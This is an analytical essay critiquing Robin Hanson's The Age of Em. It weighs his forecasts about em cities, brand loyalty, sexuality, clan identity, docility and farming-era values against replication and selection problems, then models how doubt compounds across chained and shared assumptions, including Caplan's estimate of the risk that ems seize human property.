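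Ems might still gather in cities to learn from their neighbours, but Hanson's other forecasts weaken this reason. He expects teams in mass labour markets to be copied together, to end or retire together and to socialise mostly among themselves. Such a team could work in a single building anywhere with cheap electricity and cold water. Another reader noted that Google already chose sites near dams or in Iceland for its data centres. When other readers imagined ems living online or in a few data centres instead of in cities, Hanson answered that "tightly clustered data centers are cities". That is a reasonable definition, but under it a thousand scattered clusters would be a thousand cities, and he forecasts only a few.

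The delay limit gives ems a good reason to live near the people they work with, but it doesn't give a trillion ems a reason to live near each other. It also limits the size of any city they could share. If every kilo-em has to be within 15 kilometres of every other, the city can be about 15 kilometres across. With buildings a kilometre high and pipes filling half the space, a trillion ems would have about 90 litres each for their computers. Nobody knows whether that is enough. In Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems*, Hanson quotes a writer named Henson, who asks how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks into smaller units, and says that failing communications contributed to the break-up of the Roman Empire. A city much wider than 15 kilometres might divide in the same way.

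The summary of this chapter on the book's website is more confident than the passage from it that Caplan reprints. In the passage, most ems "might" live in a few huge cities, while in the summary, virtual reality "puts most ems in a few big city-states".

Hanson also predicts that nations and cities would merge, and that only a few huge nations would matter. Caplan doubts that nations would merge during an era that lasts only a couple of years. An earlier post on Hanson's blog supports Caplan's doubt. In it, Hanson wondered whether politics already limits the size of today's largest cities, because neighbouring nations are reluctant to let those cities absorb their activity. Faster minds and better pipes would not remove that reluctance, and governments run by biological humans would have very little time to overcome it.

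## Social life, predicted from studies of living humans

City sizes depend partly on how much ems want each other's company, which can't be worked out from physics. For questions about what ems want, believe and feel, Hanson relies on studies of living people. Caplan stated the reasoning fairly at Econlib before attacking it: people in a certain situation tend to behave in a certain way, and ems are copies of people, so ems in that situation will tend to behave that way too. The inference can fail because the original study was wrong, because employers copy unusual people, or because the em's situation differs from the one studied.

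### From a study to a forecast

Hanson bases his forecast about brand loyalty on a 2012 study by Bart Bronnenberg and two colleagues, who looked at the groceries bought by Americans who had moved between states. Different brands are popular in different states. About 60 percent of the difference between the movers' buying habits and those of people in their new state vanished as soon as they moved, but half of the rest remained after twenty years. In a passage that Bet On It reprints, Hanson writes that this "weakly suggests" that ems will also stay loyal to brands for a long time.

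He then argues that brand owners will offer deep discounts to young ems with promising futures, because few ems are children but each child has, on average, a great many descendants. If a loyal customer brings in $10 of profit over a lifetime and a young em will have 10,000 copies, a brand owner can justify spending up to $100,000 to win her.

But Hanson also expects clans to buy as a group, which would make them better informed. He cites a later paper by Bronnenberg and colleagues for the claim that informed consumers care less about brands. In that paper, pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy over store brands 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average shopper. Hanson doesn't estimate which effect is stronger. Caplan's verdict was "Very vague, but ok." The two steps also conflict, because a discount to one young member achieves little if the clan does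 the buying.

Hanson's forecast about gay and lesbian ems relies on the same rule as his forecast of more lawyers and fewer janitors, that cheap copying turns wage differences into differences in numbers. In a passage of the book quoted in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says employers will hire relatively more "of the types that earn higher wages today", and the rule applies to kinds of people as well as kinds of jobs. Most studies at the time found that lesbians earned more than comparable heterosexual women, and that gay men earned less than comparable heterosexual men. The rule therefore predicts a larger share of lesbians among female ems and a smaller share of gay men among male ones. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that all ems earn about the same wage, so lesbian ems could not earn more. Hanson answered that his inference was about their numbers,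 not their pay.

The wage evidence has changed since he wrote. Today in the Markets' *What's behind the lesbian pay premium?* describes a review of 24 papers on rich countries between 1991 and 2018, in which lesbians earned on average 7 percent more than heterosexual women of similar age and education. The gap was largest in the United States. But *Age and the new lesbian earnings penalty* (2019), which uses American census survey data from 2012 to 2017, reports that lesbians living with a partner earned about 11 percent less than married heterosexual women, mainly because of a large penalty among the young. Both results may be correct, since they compare slightly different groups. Still, a forecast that depends on which group earns more is unreliable if that can change within a decade.

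Another reader of Overcoming Bias suspected that lesbians earned more because they have children much less often, and having children lowers wages. In Australia in 2012, 22 percent of lesbians aged 30 to 49 had children, compared with 59 percent of heterosexual women. If this difference explains the wage premium, the premium gives employers no reason to prefer lesbian ems, since hardly any em will raise a child. Hanson rightly flagged his forecast as a weak guess.

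No existing study covers clan identity, because nobody has ever had a billion copies. The nearest cases are families and identical twins, and ems will trust their clans more than people now trust either, according to the book's website. In an excerpt reprinted on Bet On It, Hanson calls the other clan members "super-twins" whom an em can talk to at any time or ask for help. He infers that ems from large clans will feel more secure in their personality and early history, and will feel like expatriates among other clans. According to the book's website, most ems will then put their personal energy into identifying with their job and team.

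Copies share more than twins do, since they have every memory in common up to the moment of copying. So if similarity makes people trust each other more, copies should trust each other a great deal. But twins also trust each other because they have spent their lives together, and a member of a clan of a billion will never meet most of the others. Hanson says it isn't clear whether copies will feel steadily less like the same person as they diverge, or will cross some threshold. Caplan doesn't see why robot-like ems would form clans at all, since they would belong to their human owners' teams.

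### How reliable the studies are

Good Authority's *What Can Social Science Tell Us?* (2008) describes an exchange in which Hanson said he had only recently come to believe that social scientists knew things. He blamed their poor reputation on experts who tell courts, legislatures and newspapers what everybody expects to hear. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied by comparing social science with the physical and biological sciences and engineering, whose research has produced things like the hydrogen bomb.

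To check a finding about behaviour, researchers usually have to repeat the study. In the best-known attempt, published in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. The main result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, in 97 percent of the original studies but only 36 percent of the repeats. The average effect in the repeats was about half as large. In social psychology, the field closest to Hanson's chapters on identity and ritual, about a quarter of the repeats gave a significant result.

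Economics experiments replicated more often in a smaller test. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, with samples large enough to give at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven (61 percent) produced a significant effect in the same direction, and the effects averaged about two thirds of the original size.

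These figures don't apply directly to Hanson's sources. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original was wrong, and many of the psychology studies were experiments on small samples, whereas Bronnenberg and his colleagues had data on the purchases of tens of thousands of households. Still, the figures suggest that Hanson should trust his economic sources more than his psychological ones and, when he cites a single experiment, expect the true effect to be smaller than the published one.

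Even a sound study's findings may apply only to the people in it. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan (2010) coined the acronym WEIRD for the usual subjects of behavioural research, who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96 percent of the subjects came from countries with 12 percent of the world's population. People elsewhere often behave differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. When Henrich and other researchers ran it in 15 small-scale societies, the societies' average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent of the money.

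Readers of Overcoming Bias raised both problems, and one complained that Hanson had defended social science without addressing either. Hanson replied that people should distinguish sloppy research from topics where insights generalise poorly. Researchers can do sloppy work on a topic where the results hold widely. He said he had tried to use the less sloppy work and to flag his uncertainty. Another comment assumed that differences between cultures would be nothing compared with those between humans and ems. Hanson answered that nobody could know this without applying standard theory.

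His distinction is correct, but it doesn't help the forecast about lesbian ems. A review of 24 papers is not sloppy, but its result may still not hold for younger Americans, let alone for ems. Some readers are less sceptical of the research itself than his critics are. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor says a book by Grossmann on the field's recent progress corrected his own bias, and he now thinks many complaints about social science are little more than straw men.

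The WEIRD problem may also matter less for ems than for humanity as a whole. Most of the highly productive people whom employers would want to copy today are educated, and many live in rich countries. Studies of American students are a poor guide to the average human, but they may be a better guide to the originals of the largest clans. But Hanson expects those clans to live on subsistence wages, and almost none of the usual study subjects do.

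### How selection changes the average

Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most wages, and he compares ems with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. People like that differ from the average in many ways, so a finding about average people may not hold for them. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that productivity follows a bell curve and that employers copy the thousand most productive of 7.5 billion people. Those thousand are on average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people vary. For any other trait,

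shift = r × 5.3

where the shift is how far the average em differs from the average human, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the trait and productivity. If r is 0.1, a weak correlation, the average em is about half a standard deviation above the human average, which is well within the ordinary range. If r is 0.5, the shift is about 2.7, a level that only one person in about 260 reaches. The formula assumes that a correlation among ordinary workers still holds among the most extreme ones, which nobody has checked.

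Brand loyalty probably has little to do with productivity, so selection should hardly affect it. Hanson forecasts that selection will make ems tend to be married, religious, gritty, extraverted, conscientious and early risers, because such people are more productive today. The formula supports this reasoning, since even a weak correlation with productivity noticeably shifts a trait's average when selection is so strong.

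This method works less well for marriage, which takes two people. The originals might well have been married, but their spouses were not necessarily stars too. To keep such a marriage going, somebody would have to pay for hardware that costs more than the spouse earns. Otherwise the em would have to find a new partner in another large clan, and the original's marriage is weak evidence that the em would.

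With so few originals, chance matters too. If there are 300 large clans, half of them female, and 2 percent of women are lesbians, we would expect three lesbian clans, give or take about two. A wage premium of 7 percent is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which would raise the expected number to about five. Chance could easily hide or reverse this difference. It has much less effect on forecasts about what nearly everyone does, such as making friends, because almost any 300 people will include plenty who do it.

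Employers also can't copy people who refuse. In his *Guardian* review of the book, Steven Poole wrote that he would take a proposal to upload his consciousness and destroy his body as a threat of murder. He thought ems, whose minds would be identical to human ones, might feel the same about deleting copies, in which case many of the stranger social forecasts would fail. Hanson replied in *Guardian on Age of Em* that a few willing people out of billions would be enough to fill the em world, and that if there were only a few, each would earn trillions.

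This is a good answer, and it shows that selection can help Hanson's argument. We can learn little about ems from ordinary people's horror of destructive scanning, because the horrified would not volunteer. But Hanson can't then assume that ems are ordinary in other respects without checking each one. People willing to undergo destructive scanning would probably also have unusual views about death, identity and religion. Hanson forecasts that ems will be religious by considering only productivity, but religious people might be less willing to volunteer even if they are more productive.

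### Workaholics, elites or robots

Caplan takes the selection argument much further. He thinks employers would copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint, which would make most of Hanson's detailed predictions roughly the opposite of what would happen. When Hanson asked him to judge the book against simple standard theory, he answered at Econlib that the analysis depends entirely on which people employers emulate, and that no simple standard theory of that exists.

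Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have always varied greatly in how long they work and how much they submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs. People in rich countries now accept far more explicit ranking at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Historians still use analogies with living people to understand those workers, so he thinks we can do the same for somewhat more submissive and hard-working ems.

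The book suggests that ems might work 12 hours per subjective day. That is 84 hours a week with no days off, which is slightly above the historical range, or 72 hours with one day off, which is within it. Neither schedule is so long that family life and friendship would disappear, since people in the 1840s had both.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson said he and Caplan agree that the driving factor is competition, which will seek the most productive combinations of people, mental tweaks, training and work habits. He concluded that the best evidence about ems is the most productive people alive today or known from history, and said that those he knows are not remotely robot-like. He had used dozens of articles on what correlates with productivity at work, and none claimed that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan to name some such workers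 or cite a study.

Caplan answered Hanson that this literature covers workers who are free to quit, and that ems might not be. He is right about the sample, which has the same kind of problem as relying on American students. But his objection mainly concerns what motivates workers, and whether owners could hold ems by force depends on law and politics. The objection is not evidence that people without much personality do complex jobs well.

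He gave a more direct reason in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*. A docile slave is more profitable than a defiant one because the owner spends nothing on forcing him to comply. He had also argued that docile workers would not ask for high pay. A reader of Overcoming Bias thought this argument was clearly wrong. In Hanson's world, competition sets the wage, and an em either accepts it or does not exist, so an employer gains nothing from an em too meek to ask for more. This defeats the argument about pay, but docile ems would still be cheaper to supervise.

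Another reader thought machines without human minds would take over the service roles that call for docility. Many people already prefer to order food or a taxi through a screen, and few jobs need everything a human can do. If machines took over these roles, the jobs left for ems would be those that need initiative and judgement, and employers would have less reason to choose meek people. Simple service work is easier to automate than most jobs, so this argument has some force even though Hanson assumes that other software will still be far from human ability.

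If docility has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity in em jobs, then by the formula above selection could make the average em about one standard deviation more docile than the average human, or more docile than about 85 percent of people. An office full of such workers would still have friendships, quarrels and gossip. For the average em to be four standard deviations more docile, which is closer to what Caplan describes, the correlation would have to be about 0.75, and personality traits very rarely predict anything that well. Nobody has measured the correlation for em jobs, and it could be negative. Caplan's version is plausible only if owners choose ems for docility itself as well as productivity, so it depends on his view that humans will own ems completely.

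Hanson's comparison with today's elite also has a weakness. Billionaires and heads of state got where they are partly by beating rivals, taking risks and being lucky. A clan in a mass labour market would succeed by doing the same few hours' work extremely well, many thousands of times. The best people at this may not be famous, and some may be rather dull. One of Hanson's readers expected selection for productivity to favour what he called nerdiness, "only sometimes useful and sometimes crazy", and to narrow the range of personality types drastically. This outcome seems more likely than a world of robots, and it would still make studies of average people less useful.

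Hanson's broader defence, on Overcoming Bias, was that he couldn't see most of the book's details depending much on how robot-like ems are, within the usual human range. His examples were low wages and fast growth, how long a career lasts at different speeds, traffic and city size, delays in virtual meetings, short-lived spurs, and cheap training by copying a few trained workers. He is mostly right about these, but none of them concerns love, religion, identity, friendship or values, the topics where Caplan's objection is strongest. The use of spurs does depend on personality, because an em has to be comfortable with ending after a few hours, and docile workaholics would suit that part of the forecast even better than Hanson's elite.

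### What carries over to a new world

Even a perfect study of exactly the right people would only describe how they behave in the human world. Musgrave called the book a wager that much of social theory is universal, and thinks the biggest argument in social science should be about which parts of human society would arise among any large group of agents, and which come from limits shared by creatures with DNA that evolved on a sunlit planet. Musgrave wants social scientists to work with ethologists, who study animal behaviour, to find out.

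Ems fall partly on each side of this line. They have no DNA and no sunlit planet, but their brains are copies of brains that evolved with both. The cause of a human habit may therefore still be present among ems, as limited money is, or be gone, as pregnancy is. Sometimes the original reason for a habit is gone, but the part of the brain that produces it remains.

| Forecast or habit | Likely cause among people today | Is the cause present among ems? |
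|---|---|---|
| Discounts to win young customers | Profit from customers who stay loyal | Yes, if ems stay loyal |
| Concern with status | Limited places at the top, and inherited tendencies | Yes |
| Romantic pairs | Inherited feelings that helped parents raise children | The feelings remain, but few ems have children |
| Calmer, more trusting behaviour with age | Experience, or changes in the ageing body | Only the experience |
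| Farming-era values | Low income, or hunger, disease and insecurity | Low income, without the hunger or disease |

The discounts would work on any customers who stay loyal, human or not. But Hanson relies on inherited feelings when he expects the demand for sex and romantic pairs to persist, even though ems don't need sex to reproduce. He admits that clans might suppress this demand, as happened with eunuchs. As people alter ems over time, he expects some features of the mind to last longer than others, especially those that support social interaction and those that humans share with most mammals. He thinks inclinations for art, sex or parenting are more likely to weaken. This ranking is sensible, but it means that some of his forecasts about romance would hold only for a time.

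The blog The Winding Number's *A review of "Age of Em" by Robin Hanson* (2020) criticises the ems as absurdly human-like, citing among other examples Hanson's claim that em minds will age with subjective experience. The criticism is unfair to the premise, because a copy of a human mind should be human-like at first, but ageing is a good example. Hanson expects most ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more, so he predicts more trust and composure and less lying, crime and neuroticism. This forecast is sound if older people are calmer because they have learned from experience, but if they are calmer because their hormones and tissues have changed, it depends on whether the emulation reproduces those changes.

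Hanson's own view of history makes the problem harder. He argues that people's habits and attitudes differed greatly between foraging, farming and industrial societies, and will differ as much again among ems. Caplan disagrees at Econlib, saying that Shakespeare's characters and the ancient Roman historians make at least as much sense to him as modern ones. Hanson noticed that this seems inconsistent with Caplan's belief that ems will be nothing like people. But Hanson has a similar difficulty, because if attitudes change so much with circumstances, studies of people in industrial societies are an uncertain guide to people in a very different one. He can reply that human nature stays the same while its expression depends on the situation. But then he needs to know how people behave in situations like an em's, and nearly all the detailed studies come from rich industrial countries.

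Hanson's most ambitious use of studies of living humans is his forecast that ems will return to farming-era values. He says that subsistence farmers had values like those of poor or conservative people today, and that foragers had values like those of rich or liberal people. Because ems are poor, he expects them to value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work more than people in rich countries do, and to value sharing, leisure, travel and variety less. But he expects their attitudes to sex to stay closer to those of foragers.

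Caplan objected that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, and that rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson answered that he had just cited studies showing strong correlations between the culture and the wealth of nations, and had explained in some detail which kind of conservatism he meant. That settles what he meant by the word, but a pattern across nations need not hold among individuals. Rich nations also differ from poor ones in schooling, health, city life and safety, and any of these could explain their liberal values.

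Those other differences matter a great deal for ems. Poor farmers faced hunger, disease and early death, which might explain why they valued order and religion. Hanson's ems have little money, but they suffer no hunger or sickness and live in spectacular virtual surroundings. They are also more accomplished than almost anyone alive today, and most of them live in enormous cities. If insecurity made farmers conservative, ems might hold the values of comfortable professionals despite their low incomes.

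It is also unclear how ems would come to hold farming-era values. A society's values shift partly because each generation grows up in new conditions, and Hanson expects em children to be rare. A commenter at Econlib named George argued that because copying and deletion would be so easy, ems would never form a culture of their own and would have only what their biological originals brought with them. This goes too far, because a clan that lasts for subjective centuries has time to develop customs. But most workers at any moment would be recent copies of people who had reached their peak, and the first originals would have grown up in the industrial world. Employers could still bring about the change by choosing clans with farming-era values, if those clans worked better. The cause would then be selection, and Hanson would need evidence that those values make people productive, not that poverty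 produces them.

Hanson reasons more carefully about sickness in one of the pages reprinted by Bet On It. People today sometimes pretend to be ill to escape social obligations. Ems never fall physically ill, so Hanson suggests that they may come to expect temporary mental illness instead. Caplan found this puzzling, since Hanson says elsewhere that em minds suffer from software rot, and he doubted that robot-like ems would make excuses for anything. But Hanson asks what the habit does for people instead of simply assuming that ems would share it. He notices that ems would still have obligations they want to avoid, and looks for another excuse they could use. He may have overlooked how an employer would respond. A saved copy of a healthy worker is always available, so an em who claims to be having a bad day risks being replaced.

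## How doubt adds up when many inferences are combined

Hanson's forecasts about wages, growth, cities and social life each have their own weak points. He combines them into one detailed picture, the baseline scenario, and often uses the result of one chapter as an input to another. How much doubt this adds depends on how the forecasts are connected.

### Rules for building the scenario

Sandberg quotes Hanson's procedure in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*. Hanson sets the defining assumptions, collects arguments about what tends to go with them, and tries to fit these into a single consistent description. When one option is clearly the most likely, he picks it. When several seem about equally likely, or he can't tell, he tends to pick a "simple" one that is easier to analyse. Sandberg adds that, unless the scenario gives a compelling reason for change, Hanson assumes things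 will behave as they have in the past or as mainstream models predict.

For example, Hanson's arguments gave a wide range for the economic doubling time, but in a passage that Econlib quotes, he wrote that he would "choose an economic doubling time of 1 month" for the rest of the book. He uses that figure to estimate how fast an em must run for its job to last a whole career, then uses that speed to estimate how close together ems must live to talk without lag. If he had kept the whole range, he would have had to describe a different city for each value.

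Picking the simple option makes the analysis possible, but it doesn't make that option more likely. If three options are equally likely, the simple one has a one in three chance of being right. A scenario with five independent choices of this kind has a 1 in 243 chance of being right about all five.

Even choosing the most likely option at each step doesn't always produce the most likely scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance that governments regulate ems lightly, in which case three typical speeds are equally likely, and a 40 percent chance that a world government makes every em run at one legal speed. Following his rules, Hanson would choose light regulation and then one of the three speeds, a combination with a 20 percent chance. The world with one legal speed is twice as likely. This problem can arise whenever an author settles one question before turning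 to the next.

Requiring consistency doesn't prevent this, since both of those worlds are consistent. It does rule out some combinations, such as kilo-ems who chat comfortably across an ocean, but a great many remain.

### One scenario or several

Most professional scenario writers write more than one scenario. Schoemaker's *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995), which Hanson cites, describes the approach for managers. To counter overconfidence and tunnel vision, a planner identifies the basic trends and uncertainties and builds a series of scenarios from them. For ems, a planner might ask whether governments will limit copying and whether engineers will learn to redesign minds. The answers to these two yes-or-no questions combine into four possible worlds. The planner would describe all four, while Hanson describes the one in which both answers are no.

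CFG, a European think tank, used a larger version of this method for its scenarios about advanced AI. It began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, ruling out an arms race between the United States and China without AI that speeds up AI research removed 128 combinations. CFG grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. These don't cover everything that might happen, because CFG also left out some worlds it considered plausible but less important to policymakers.

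Hanson writes that building a single straightforward scenario "seems taboo among many professional futurists". Baum, who works in the field, replies that in his experience futurists are open to many approaches and have no reason to reject this one. CFG's practice supports Baum, since one of its sources was a single detailed timeline of AI that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Sandberg suggests a better explanation than taboo, namely that anyone who makes one forecast will usually be wrong.

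Hanson answers this by treating his scenario as the centre of a cluster of similar ones. The summary of his chapter on variations lists 13 possible changes, including smaller cities, faster progress in other AI and laws against copying. If each could happen or not, the em world would have 8,192 versions. Nobody could describe them all, but Baum notes that Hanson gives the variations only brief attention. Readers therefore learn much more about the central scenario than about how far the cluster extends.

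### When each step needs the one before

Suppose a forecast follows only if every step of an argument holds. If each step has probability p, given that the earlier ones held, then the whole argument holds with probability

P = p^n

where n is the number of steps. Ten steps at 90 percent leave 35 percent, and twenty leave 12 percent. An author can be fairly sure of every step and still be probably wrong about the conclusion.

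People are bad at allowing for the way doubt adds up. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, though two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to believe.

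Sandberg applies this to scenarios in general, since each added detail makes a scenario more compelling but less likely. Planners who write several scenarios can reply that the details only help readers imagine the range, and that no single story should be taken by itself. Hanson can't make that reply so easily, because he has one scenario and his rules require its details to fit together, which makes a story more persuasive. But the book isn't much of a story. Baum compares it to an encyclopedia and complains that it is hard to read straight through, so readers may be less likely to be swayed by a plot.

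Most of Hanson's arguments have far fewer than twenty steps, but some are long enough for the multiplication to matter. For example, he forecasts that poverty will make ems religious, as it is supposed to have made farmers. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that em wages fall as far as he says, a 50 percent chance that low income alone, without hunger or disease, makes people religious, and a 50 percent chance that ems who remember growing up in the industrial world would change their values in time. The forecast then has a probability of about 22 percent, even though its starting point, low wages, is among the best-supported results in the book.

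### When many forecasts share a few assumptions

Most of the book is not one long chain of inferences, so Hanson could be wrong about swearing and still be right about cooling pipes. If the book contained 100 unrelated forecasts, each with a 70 percent chance of coming true, about 70 would, and the number would nearly always be between 60 and 80. The chance that all 100 came true would be about one in three thousand trillion. So a critic who calls the whole scenario practically impossible and an admirer who expects most of it to happen could both be right.

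But Hanson's forecasts are related. Suppose instead that all 100 are correct if a single assumption is true and wrong if it is false, and that the assumption has a 70 percent chance of being true. The average number of correct forecasts is still 70, but either all 100 will be correct or none will. Sharing an assumption makes it far more likely that all the forecasts are right, and far more likely that all are wrong, than if they were independent.

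Hanson's dispute with Caplan gives a rough idea of how strong this effect is in the book. The Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status* recounts that Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted only 63 percent from the particulars, and he found that half of the disagreements, on six claims, came from Caplan's belief that employers would copy robot-like people. Without that belief, he wrote on the blog, Caplan would have scored him as only 31 percent wrong.

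Someone who accepts Caplan's other objections, but gives his prediction of robot-like workers only a one in four chance, should expect about 61 percent of such claims to be right. That figure is a weighted average of two outcomes, about 69 percent if employers copied ordinary personalities and 37 percent if they copied robot-like ones. The sample is only five pages, and the two men disagreed about how to count, but one assumption accounts for a striking number of the failures.

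Doubts about an assumption that many forecasts share therefore matter more than doubts about any single forecast. Sandberg proposes looking for the smallest changes to the assumptions that would radically change the outcome. He asks, for example, what it would take to make em lives precious or to make change slow. A six-month delay in opening factories would be enough to slow change. It would also alter Hanson's forecasts of careers and typical speeds, but would hardly affect his account of romance.

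### Multiplying too much

Dividing a true forecast into enough steps can also make it look very unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages in 2015 that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 2 percent chance, which is what six stages at 50 percent each come to, but Trump won the nomination.

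*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of how multiplying the probabilities of many steps can mislead. Forecasters often use each step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that all the earlier steps succeeded. They also overlook other ways of reaching the same result. Because people prefer to give each step a middling probability, a sceptic can push the answer towards zero just by listing more steps.

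The first of these errors is easy to make about ems. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that anyone manages to emulate a brain this century, and a 30 percent chance that computers become cheap enough to run emulations for an ordinary wage. Multiplying these gives a 6 percent chance of cheap ems. But emulation requires very powerful computers, so if it works, computing is probably cheap. If the chance of cheap computers in that case is 80 percent, the chance of cheap ems is 16 percent.

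Caplan's argument that "hundreds of bottlenecks" will prevent monthly doubling is open to the same criticism. If an economy had an independent 99 percent chance of overcoming each of 300 bottlenecks, it would have about a 5 percent chance of overcoming them all. But an economy that had already overcome 200 would clearly be very good at it, so its chance of overcoming each of the rest would be better than 99 percent. Caplan could reply that the remaining bottlenecks would be harder, since he thinks obstacles multiply as growth speeds up.

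Ems might also be religious for a reason unrelated to poverty, if employers copy religious people because they are more productive. If this second route has a 30 percent chance, independently of the first, the forecast that ems will be religious rises from 22 percent to about 46 percent. Hanson could then be right about religion even if his theory about farmers is wrong.

Yudkowsky criticised a blogger's calculation about reviving frozen patients, but the blogger still defends multiplying probabilities. He used conditional probabilities throughout. For example, he reasons that if a patient's revival had got as far as running an emulation, cost would probably not be an obstacle, because computers would have to be cheap by then. He also points out that companies routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than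 guessing the total. However, those companies can measure the rate for each step, which nobody can do for a world of ems.

### Hanson's own figures

Hanson puts the odds of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". Near the start of the book, he also says he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations given his key assumptions, and at least 10 percent without them.

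Hanson's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is the chance that his exact scenario happens, with every detail right. The figure is easy to misread. Introducing an interview with Hanson, Danaylov hoped that the future described in the book was as far from reality as the estimate. Twenty independent claims, each 70 percent likely, already have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true, and the book makes hundreds. Any forecast this detailed would have odds at least as bad, so we can't use the figure to judge whether Hanson's is a good one.

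The other two figures can be compared, using

U = C × P + D × (1 − P)

If the analysis usefully informs 10 percent of all futures and 30 percent of those in which its key assumptions hold, and is useless whenever the assumptions fail, then the probability that they hold is one third. If it is useful in even 5 percent of the futures where they fail, that probability is only one fifth.

Both of Hanson's figures are minimums, so this doesn't measure his beliefs. Still, one third or less seems at odds with his statement that the next era is likely to arise from emulations. He could reconcile them by saying that ems are likely but that his other assumptions, such as free markets and slow progress in other AI, are less so. In that case, the scenario he analyses is much less likely than ems.

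Recent progress in other kinds of AI has made the assumptions look less likely. If P, the probability that they hold, were 5 percent, futures in which they hold would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall probability that the analysis is useful. For that overall probability to reach 10 percent, the analysis would also have to be useful in about 9 percent of the futures in which the assumptions fail. Whether that is plausible depends on what "usefully informed" means.

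Hanson's advice in the book shows how much the 10 percent estimate depends on what counts as useful. He tells readers to diversify their assets away from wages, which would be good advice in any future where machines do most jobs, whether or not they are ems. Sandberg similarly writes that the basic economic arguments seem fairly robust whatever the social details, because workers that can be copied would make the economy grow radically. By that standard, the book might usefully inform far more than 10 percent of futures. But Hanson also tells readers who want to found a large clan to be very productive when the em era starts, which helps only if employers copy people. If a future has to resemble the em world closely for the book to count as useful, 10 percent looks much too high.

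An analysis can also mislead people in the futures it gets wrong. Suppose acting on the book brings a gain in 30 percent of futures and a loss in the other 70 percent. Acting on it is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about 2.3 times the loss. If the gain comes in only 10 percent of futures, it has to be more than nine times the loss. Diversifying costs little, so it is worthwhile in both cases. Subsidising the arrival of ems might not be, because Baum thinks it could be dangerous.

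Sarma and colleagues add that telling decision-makers an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't help them much, because they need to know whether their actions would change it. They recommend forecasts that answer conditional questions, such as how the future differs under different policies. Hanson presents his scenario as a starting point for such forecasts, and it could be one, but a single figure for its usefulness doesn't show which policies it can help with.

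In a 2017 email published on Daily Speculations, Hanson said that his book was unusually clear about uncertainty for a work of futurism, because he gave overall probabilities early and qualified particular forecasts throughout. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor agrees that he shows appropriate uncertainty, and would have found many more caveats annoying. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, accepts that Hanson avoids a charge of overconfidence by giving probabilities, but finds it odd to give so much detail about something so uncertain.

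The amount of detail is less odd if most of it doesn't support other claims. An extra forecast about swearing lowers the chance that the whole book is right, but leaves the forecast of wages as likely as before. However, Hanson mostly expresses his uncertainty in words. When he writes that a study "weakly suggests" something, readers can't tell whether he means 55 percent or 75, so they can't work out how much doubt carries over from one chapter to a later one. Giving a probability for each of the twenty or so results that he reuses most often would have helped more than the three overall figures.

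### A small risk repeated many times

Compounding doubt also affects the forecast for biological humans, who are supposed to live off their property while ems do the work. Hanson argues that ems might leave them alone for the same reasons that workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and workers have social ties to retirees. Most ems would also retire eventually, so they would have their own reasons to want retirees to be safe.

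Caplan objected at Econlib that this ignores how fast ems live. They experience millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he wrote, the chance of a seizure in a human year is around 40 percent. The formula is

R = 1 − (1 − h)^n

where h is the risk per generation and n is the number of generations. For R to reach 40 percent with h at 0.5 percent, n has to be about 100. At Hanson's typical speed, a year contains a thousand subjective years, so each generation could last only ten years. Caplan doesn't define an em generation. A human generation lasts about 25 years or more, and an em might work for a couple of centuries before it retires.

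| Length of an em generation | Generations in a calendar year | Risk of seizure in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 200 subjective years | 5 | 2.5% | 5% |

If generations are as long as human ones, Caplan's one-year figure falls by more than half, to 18 percent, which is still an alarming risk. If a generation lasts as long as an em's working life, the risk nearly disappears. It isn't obvious which length is right. Ems rarely have children, and employers can keep restarting workers from old archive copies, so new generations might not replace old ones as they do among people.

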